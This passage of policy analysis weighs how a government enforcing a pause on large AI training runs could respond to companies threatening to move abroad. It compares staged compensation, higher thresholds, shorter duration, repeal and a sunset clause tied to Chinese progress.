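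A government can keep the whole restriction in place by compensating companies, but it has to spread the payments out and end them if a company moves its training abroad. A company given $15 billion at the start could take the money and still gain by leaving. If it instead received $3 billion a year for five years, it would give up the remaining payments by leaving. Voters might object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies to obey the law, and compensation doesn't address concerns about China.

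| Concession | Would it remove the reason to leave? | Would it answer the rival-state argument? | What would remain of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter duration | Yes, if the cut is large enough | Partly | The full restriction, for less time |
| Slightly higher threshold | Not for the largest developers | Very little | Most of it |
| Much higher threshold | Yes | Mostly | Very little |
| Compensation in instalments | Yes, if it is large enough | No | All of it |
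| Full repeal | Yes, if companies expect it to last | Yes | Nothing |

Only repeal fully answers both arguments, but it gives up everything the pause was meant to achieve. A government that worried mainly about China could instead write into the law that the pause would end if Chinese developers passed a stated level of capability. Companies would then gain nothing by threatening to leave. However, officials would need a reliable way to measure Chinese progress, and companies that wanted the pause to end would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.
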